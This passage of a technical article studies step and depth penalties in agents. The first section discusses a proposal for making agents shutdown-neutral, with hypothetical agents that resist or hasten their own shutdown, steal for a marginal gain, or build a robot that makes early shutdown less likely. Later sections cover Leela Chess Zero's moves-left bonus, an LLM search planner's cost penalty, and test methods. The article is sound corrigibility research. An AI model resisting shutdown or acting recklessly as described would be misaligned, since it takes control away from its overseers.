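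They also tested a way of training agents to have these preferences. Their agents collected coins of different values in small grids. In one grid, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that delayed the end by four more. Each agent played the same grid repeatedly, with no memory of its earlier runs. The more often it repeated a run length, the less reward it got for each coin.

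Suppose the shrinking factor is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run twice. On its third run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't alternate deliberately because it has no record of its earlier runs, so its best strategy is to press the button half the time. Whichever length it chooses, it should collect the most valuable coins it can reach.

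The trained agents learned to do both, and they needed only a few more runs than agents trained in the usual way. This is encouraging evidence that the reward works. But the grids were tiny, and the agents stored a separate set of values for each situation. The experiment didn't test whether a capable agent would let people shut it down.

Thornley and colleagues argue that the ideal agent would sometimes press the delay button, because never pressing it would reveal a preference for shorter runs. A more capable agent with that preference might accept a loss to hasten its own shutdown, for example by misbehaving on purpose. They raise the same objection to a rival proposal, in which the agent's goal is to be shut down and it earns shutdown through useful work. Pac-Man running at the ghost is a simple case of the same behaviour.

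### Objections to the proposal

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs would resist shutdown half the time only if it were certain how long each run would last. In practice, the agent might survive after allowing shutdown or be shut down despite resisting. Both lengths are possible whichever it chooses, so it compares its options separately for each length, as in the paperclip example.

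Recklessness is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can either work for $1 or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of being shut down early if it steals and a 1% chance if it works. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working yields $100 on average and stealing $3, yet the agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to treat stealing as bad. That works for mistakes that people notice and can recover from, but not if the first reckless act does permanent damage.

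The agent isn't as careless about accidents, because Thornley counts only a specific shutdown signal as the end of a run. Suppose a litter-collecting robot can cross a busy road now or wait one step, and shutdown will come at step 5 either way. If it crosses, it has an even chance of earning 4 points or being wrecked and earning nothing, for an average of 2. Waiting earns 3, so it waits. If a depth penalty stopped when the robot was wrecked, the robot could choose to cross instead, because a wreck would spare it the remaining penalties.

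The agent may also prevent shutdown without meaning to. It could build a paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut it down, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Another difficulty arises when the agent can commit to something before it learns how a chance event turns out. Suppose it has earned $2 and a coin toss will decide what comes next. If the coin lands heads, the run will be long but earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the run will probably be shut down early, but will earn another $3 if it continues. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that makes early shutdown less likely after tails. This raises the share of long runs that earn the extra $3, so the average total in a long run rises from $2.50 to $3.33. Short runs still earn $2. The agent therefore builds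 the robot if it costs nothing, even though it would not pay to resist shutdown after seeing the result of the toss.

Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because they take resources. In this example, an agent that gives both run lengths equal weight and pays for the robot in either case has an incentive to build it only if it costs less than about 42 cents.

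## Tuning and testing a penalty in working systems

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that volunteers train and maintain. It uses a neural network to estimate each side's chances and a search that looks ahead using those estimates. Like DeepMind's chess network, it tended to make aimless moves in winning positions. Its developers have been adjusting a preference for shorter wins since 2020, so its settings are an example of such a preference in a program that competes at the highest level.

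### Leela's bonus for shorter wins

Leela Chess Zero's developers first tried an experimental option, "short-sightedness", which treated longer lines of play as more likely to end in a draw (*Recent Releases of lc0*). This resembles a discount factor, since it moves the value of a distant win closer to that of a draw. Version 0.26 removed the option because nobody had found a reliable use for it (*LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*).

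By then Leela Chess Zero had a replacement. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce "shuffling". Counting steps would not have done this, because Leela's search usually stops long before the end of the game, so the depth of a line shows only how far the program has looked, not how far away mate is.

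Leela uses the prediction when it chooses which move to examine next. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes Leela as adding two numbers for each move. The first is Q, the average value of all the positions examined after that move. The second is an exploration term, which is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The moves-left bonus is a small, optional third number. It doesn't change Q, but it makes the search examine quicker wins more often, and Leela generally plays the move it has examined most.

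Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the settings that control the bonus:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.80 | Q must be above 0.80 or below −0.80 for the bonus to apply |
| Slope | 0.00 | Sets the bonus for each move by which the game gets shorter |
| Maximum effect | 0.03 | Caps the bonus |
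| Constant, scaled and quadratic factors | 0, 1.65, −0.65 | Adjust the bonus according to Q |

A slope of exactly zero would switch the bonus off, but the list gives these values to two decimal places, so a slope of 0.0027 would also appear as 0.00. With the default factors, the bonus for a winning side is

(slope × reduction in length, up to the cap) × (1.65 × Q − 0.65 × Q²)

The second bracket equals 1 when Q is 1 and about 0.90 when Q is 0.80, so it makes little difference in the range where the bonus applies. A losing side instead gets the bonus for lengthening the game.

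### What the bonus can trade away

In recent tournaments, Leela has used a slope of 0.0027. The network predicts how many plies remain in the game, so a move that shortens the game by eight plies gains 8 × 0.0027 = 0.0216, and one that lengthens it by four loses 0.0108.

Suppose Leela is winning with Q = 0.95 and has these two candidate moves. The second bracket is then 0.98, which reduces the two amounts to 0.0212 and 0.0106. If the quick move has a Q of 0.94 and the slow one 0.96, their totals are 0.94 + 0.0212 = 0.961 and 0.96 − 0.0106 = 0.949. Leela therefore favors the quick move, although its estimated chance of winning is slightly higher with the slow one.

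The cap takes effect at 0.03 / 0.0027, or about 11 plies, so a move that shortens the game by 50 plies gets no larger a bonus than one that shortens it by 12. Since the cap applies in both directions, the bonus can separate two moves by at most 0.06. This equals 6 percentage points of winning chance if the slower move turns draws into wins, but 3 points if it turns losses into wins, because the second change raises Q by 2 rather than 1.

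These limits apply to a single decision, but a program could in principle make the same trade on every turn. The threshold limits how far Q can fall this way, because the bonus no longer applies once Q reaches 0.80, which could mean an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of a draw. Version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and replaced the abrupt cutoff with a gradual one (Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*), so the bonus just above 0.80 is smaller than the formula gives.

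Once a search has proved a forced mate, Leela does not need the estimate. Since version 0.25, it has chosen shorter proven mates over longer ones. Length therefore decides between proven wins, has a small effect when a win is likely, and has no effect when the game is open.

### How the settings changed

The settings that Leela Chess Zero publishes for the Top Chess Engine Championship once gave much more weight to game length. The table's last two columns show the bonus for a move that shortens the game by 20 plies, first in a position that Leela is somewhat more likely to win, then in one that is nearly won.

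| Final match | Slope | Cap | Threshold | Bonus at Q = 0.5 | Bonus at Q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 18 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.133 |
| Seasons 19 and 20 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Seasons 24 to 26 | 0.0027 | 0.03 (default) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.029 |

In season 18, Leela would have accepted a 0.07 loss of value at Q = 0.5 to save 20 plies. That is a lot to give up when the win is not yet secure. The later settings keep the preference for speed but limit it to games that are almost over.

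Leela lost all six of these matches to Stockfish, scoring between 43 and 48 points out of 100. We can't tell from the scores whether the bonus helped, because the networks and Stockfish also changed between seasons. Brian Richardson wrote in the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* (2021) that the moves-left head did not seem to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. This is only one user's impression, but it fits a bonus designed to act only when the game is nearly decided. A proper test would run the same version with the bonus on and off, from the same starting positions, and compare the results and game lengths.

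Stockfish also discourages shuffling before it has found a mate, but it penalises lack of progress instead of length. A line of its code quoted in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* reduces the evaluation by a fraction equal to the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, divided by 212. After 90 such plies, an advantage of 500 points counts as only 288. A capture or pawn move resets the count, so the engine will play one even if it loses part of its advantage by doing so. This kind of penalty suits tasks with recognisable milestones. A robot that makes steady progress on a long job would receive only small penalties, while the penalty for one that moves back and forth would keep growing.

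### Charging a language model for each search

Designers of *large language models*, the systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem when they let a model use a search engine. Each search takes time and money, but training a model only to answer correctly does not discourage unnecessary searches.

Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, trained a small language model to plan searches for a larger one. On each turn, the small model, or planner, either sends one or more queries to a search engine or passes everything it has found to the larger model, which writes the answer. Training changes only the planner. It attempts many questions, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to make the choices that led to high rewards.

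*Multi-hop* questions take several searches because each search depends on the answer to the previous one. In one of the paper's examples, the planner has to find the county of a city that borders the capital of the state where Levi Casey was born. It can't search for the capital until it knows that the state is South Carolina.

The reward has three parts:

reward = utility + α × economy + format

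Utility depends mainly on whether the answer is correct, which adds 1 point, and includes up to half a point for a sensible sequence of searches. The format term subtracts 1 point if the planner breaks the required format, which includes searching at least once. Economy is

max(0, 1 − turns / 5) + max(0, 1 − queries / 10)

This bonus for economy works like a penalty for each step. Another turn lowers the reward by α / 5 and another query lowers it by α / 10, so a turn with one query lowers it by 0.3 × α, which corresponds to ε. If α is 0.05, for example, the reduction is 0.015, and one more search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 1.5 percentage points.

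Mei and colleagues trained five planners, each with a different value of α, and tested them on three sets of simple questions and four sets of multi-hop questions. The table shows each planner's average results for the simple sets and for the multi-hop sets.

| α | Cost of a one-query turn | Simple: correct | Simple: turns | Multi-hop: correct | Multi-hop: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67.1% | 1.84 | 54.2% | 2.58 |
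| 0.005 | 0.0015 | 67.5% | 1.41 | 55.4% | 2.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 67.1% | 1.18 | 54.5% | 2.19 |
| 0.125 | 0.0375 | 66.6% | 1.00 | 39.2% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 67.0% | 1.00 | 39.0% | 1.00 |

Over all seven sets, the two smallest penalties, α = 0.005 and α = 0.05, cut the number of turns by about 17% and 22% respectively, with no loss of accuracy. The slight gain in accuracy at α = 0.005 may be chance, since there was only one planner for each value.

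At depth penalties of 0.125 and above, the planner always stopped after one search, the fewest that the format term allows without a separate penalty. Accuracy hardly changed on simple questions but fell by about 15 percentage points on multi-hop questions. A designer who tested only simple questions would have concluded that the largest depth penalty was best, because it nearly halved the number of turns with almost no loss of accuracy.

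### Was the charge too high?

The figures don't support the obvious explanation, that α = 0.125 passed a switching threshold above which the penalty for a second search outweighed its benefit. HotpotQA, a multi-hop set, was one of the two sources of training questions. On its test questions, the planner with α = 0.05 took 0.86 more turns on average than the one with α = 0.125, and answered 65.7% correctly, compared with 56.4%. With one query each, those extra turns would have reduced the reward by about 0.03 points at α = 0.125, but they raised the chance of earning a full point by 0.093. They would have had to include almost six extra queries for the penalty to cancel the gain.

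So even at α = 0.125, a better strategy was available that training didn't find, unless the points for a sensible sequence of searches strongly favoured stopping early. A likely reason is that a planner learns only from what it tries. If the penalty leads it to abandon second searches early in training, before it has learned to use them well, it has few chances to find out how useful they are.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that training could go wrong even without a step penalty. The utility normally subtracts half a point if the larger model could have answered correctly without the planner. This adjustment depends only on the question, so it can't change which sequence of searches is best. Yet when Mei and colleagues removed it and rewarded only correct answers, with α at 0, average accuracy on multi-hop questions fell to 38.7%. That is almost the same as for the planners that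 searched only once, although the results for this version don't include the number of turns. The step penalty may therefore have led an already fragile training process to settle on searching once, without making that the best choice.

### From explicit search to trained behaviour

For both kinds of agent, a designer can convert α into a penalty per search, compare it with the gain in accuracy, and rule out values of α that are plainly too high.

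The guarantees of explicit search don't carry over to trained planners. In an explicit search over a fixed set of plans, raising ε can never lengthen the chosen plan. But the planners' average number of turns on Musique, one of the multi-hop sets, rose from 2.48 at α = 0.005 to 2.60 at α = 0.05. The planners had not been trained on Musique questions, and they had learned general habits from other questions instead of comparing all the options for each one.

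For the same reason, a trained planner can't be relied on to use a tie-breaking penalty as small as 0.0000001. A search program compares two scores directly, so any difference that isn't lost to rounding determines which plan it chooses. Training estimates the value of a behavior from a limited number of attempts, some of which succeed by luck, and the scores of those attempts can differ by a whole point, which hides a difference of one ten-millionth.

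The two kinds of agent also respond differently when the stakes change. If a designer multiplies the value of the goal by a million, max_tree will accept far more steps on its next search. A trained planner doesn't use its reward when it acts, so it will search as often as before until someone retrains it. This makes its behaviour less sensitive to a very large utility, but a planner trained to stop after one search will do so even when the answer matters a great deal.

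Leela combines the two. The network learns to predict the game's length, and the search applies the preference for shorter wins, so a user can change the slope without retraining the network. The developers also hoped to train the preference into the network by using the bonus when generating training games. The network learns to favour the moves that the search examined most, so if the bonus directs the search towards quicker wins, later networks should favour those wins even with the bonus switched off.

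### Recording the length as well as the result

A test of a penalty has to record how long the agent took as well as whether it succeeded. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on every non-trivial chess position with three or four pieces, for which exact solutions exist. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win did not count. By this measure, the stronger of their two networks made no mistakes in 20,743 positions with a king and queen against a king, even without search.

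This is a good test of whether Leela can identify moves that keep a win. But a program could pass it by moving its queen around forever without giving mate. The researchers leave for later work the question of how often Leela moves further from mate.

Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by the length of the win, or of the loss that a wrong move would allow. With a queen against a rook, the version with search made mistakes only in positions where the win or loss was longer. An average over all positions can hide such a pattern, just as the simple questions hid one for the search planner. Testers should therefore group results by the number of steps each task needs.

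### Sweeping the penalty and rescaling the utilities

The first test is to run the same problem at many values of ε and record the chosen goal and the plan length each time. Goals A (worth 9 at 2 steps) and B (worth 10 at 12 steps), from the earlier switching-threshold example, work well here because the right answers are known. The agent should choose B below ε = 0.1, A between 0.1 and 4.5, and no action above 4.5.

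A coarse sweep might try 0, 0.0000001, 0.01, 1 and 10. If the agent chooses B at 0.01 and A at 1, the tester can halve the interval between them repeatedly. Ten halvings locate the switch to within about 0.001. Several results would show a fault:

- If the switch from B to A comes at 0.05, the program is probably charging twice for each step. This can happen when the programmer's utility function already subtracts a cost and the search subtracts another.
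- If the plan gets longer as ε rises, the penalty may have the wrong sign. Otherwise, the runs may have searched different sets of plans, for example because a time limit stopped some of them early.
- If nothing changes at any ε, the setting may not be reaching the score. Leela's version 0.26 came with a default threshold of 1.0, which Q could never exceed, so its other moves-left settings had no effect until the user lowered it.

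Running each case twice, with the list of actions reversed the second time, can reveal tied scores. If the agent's choice changes, the scores were tied. Ties are normal at ε = 0 or exactly at a threshold, but a tie at a positive ε between two equally good plans of different lengths suggests rounding.

The second test multiplies every utility by 1,024 and repeats the sweep. If ε is unchanged, both switches should move to values 1,024 times higher. If ε is also multiplied by 1,024, every choice should stay the same. If any choice changes, the program probably contains another fixed number that needs rescaling, such as a cap on a bonus or a margin within which it treats two scores as equal. Using 1,024 instead of 1,000 prevents rounding from causing a difference, because multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two is exact unless the result is too large or small to store.

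A tester can check for rounding problems by adding a large constant to every utility, including the utility of doing nothing. An agent with a depth penalty should make the same choices as before. If its choices change, then probably either the penalty is now so small relative to the utilities that it is lost to rounding, or the program is also applying a discount factor.

### Four situations that expose a faulty penalty

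The remaining tests put the agent in situations where penalties often cause problems. Each test should run until the agent stops or is clearly repeating itself.

| Situation | Correct result | Result that shows a fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: four cells in a row worth 0, 0, 0 and 10 | With ε = 0.1, the agent reaches the last cell | It stays in the first cell | The search follows one branch and requires every step to gain at least ε |
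| Goal one action beyond the horizon, with nothing else of value | It stops and reports that it found nothing | It wanders or waits forever | ε is zero or lost to rounding, or the agent has no option to stop |
| | | It reports success | The program treats "no next action" as proof that it has finished |
| Hopeless position, with a harmless way to give up | It gives up harmlessly | It hurries into a damaging end | The penalty continues after the agent gives up, or the utility doesn't count the damage |
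| Finished task, with the options to wait, leave and return, or check the work | It stops, perhaps after a few checks | It waits, or leaves and returns | ε is zero or lost to rounding |
| | | It checks without end | Each check still gains more than ε, or the penalty fades with time |

After the second test, the tester should move the goal one action closer. The agent should now set off. If it doesn't, the horizon may be one action shorter than the programmer thinks.

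The hopeless position needs a second version in which success is unlikely but possible. By raising the chance of success from zero, the tester can find the chance at which the agent starts to try, and compare it with the early-ending condition. If the agent gives up on tasks that people would want it to attempt, either ε is too large or a bad ending lowers the agent's score too little.

During these runs, the program should log the best score it finds before each action. If the world is predictable and the search is complete, that score rises by at least ε every time. A score that falls, or stays level while the agent keeps moving, reveals a fault many steps before the agent visibly goes in circles. Usually, either the search stopped early or the program reused stored scores without correcting them for depth.

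For a trained agent, each penalty value in the sweep requires a new round of training. Several runs at each value, with different random seeds, would show whether the agent stops early because of the penalty or because of an unlucky run. For the plateau test, the tester can use questions on which the first search is useless without a second. If the agent stops after one search, the tester can force it to make another and measure how many more answers it gets right. If the gain outweighs the penalty for the extra search, the agent has learned to stop too soon. Lowering the penalty may not be enough to fix this if the training itself is at fault.
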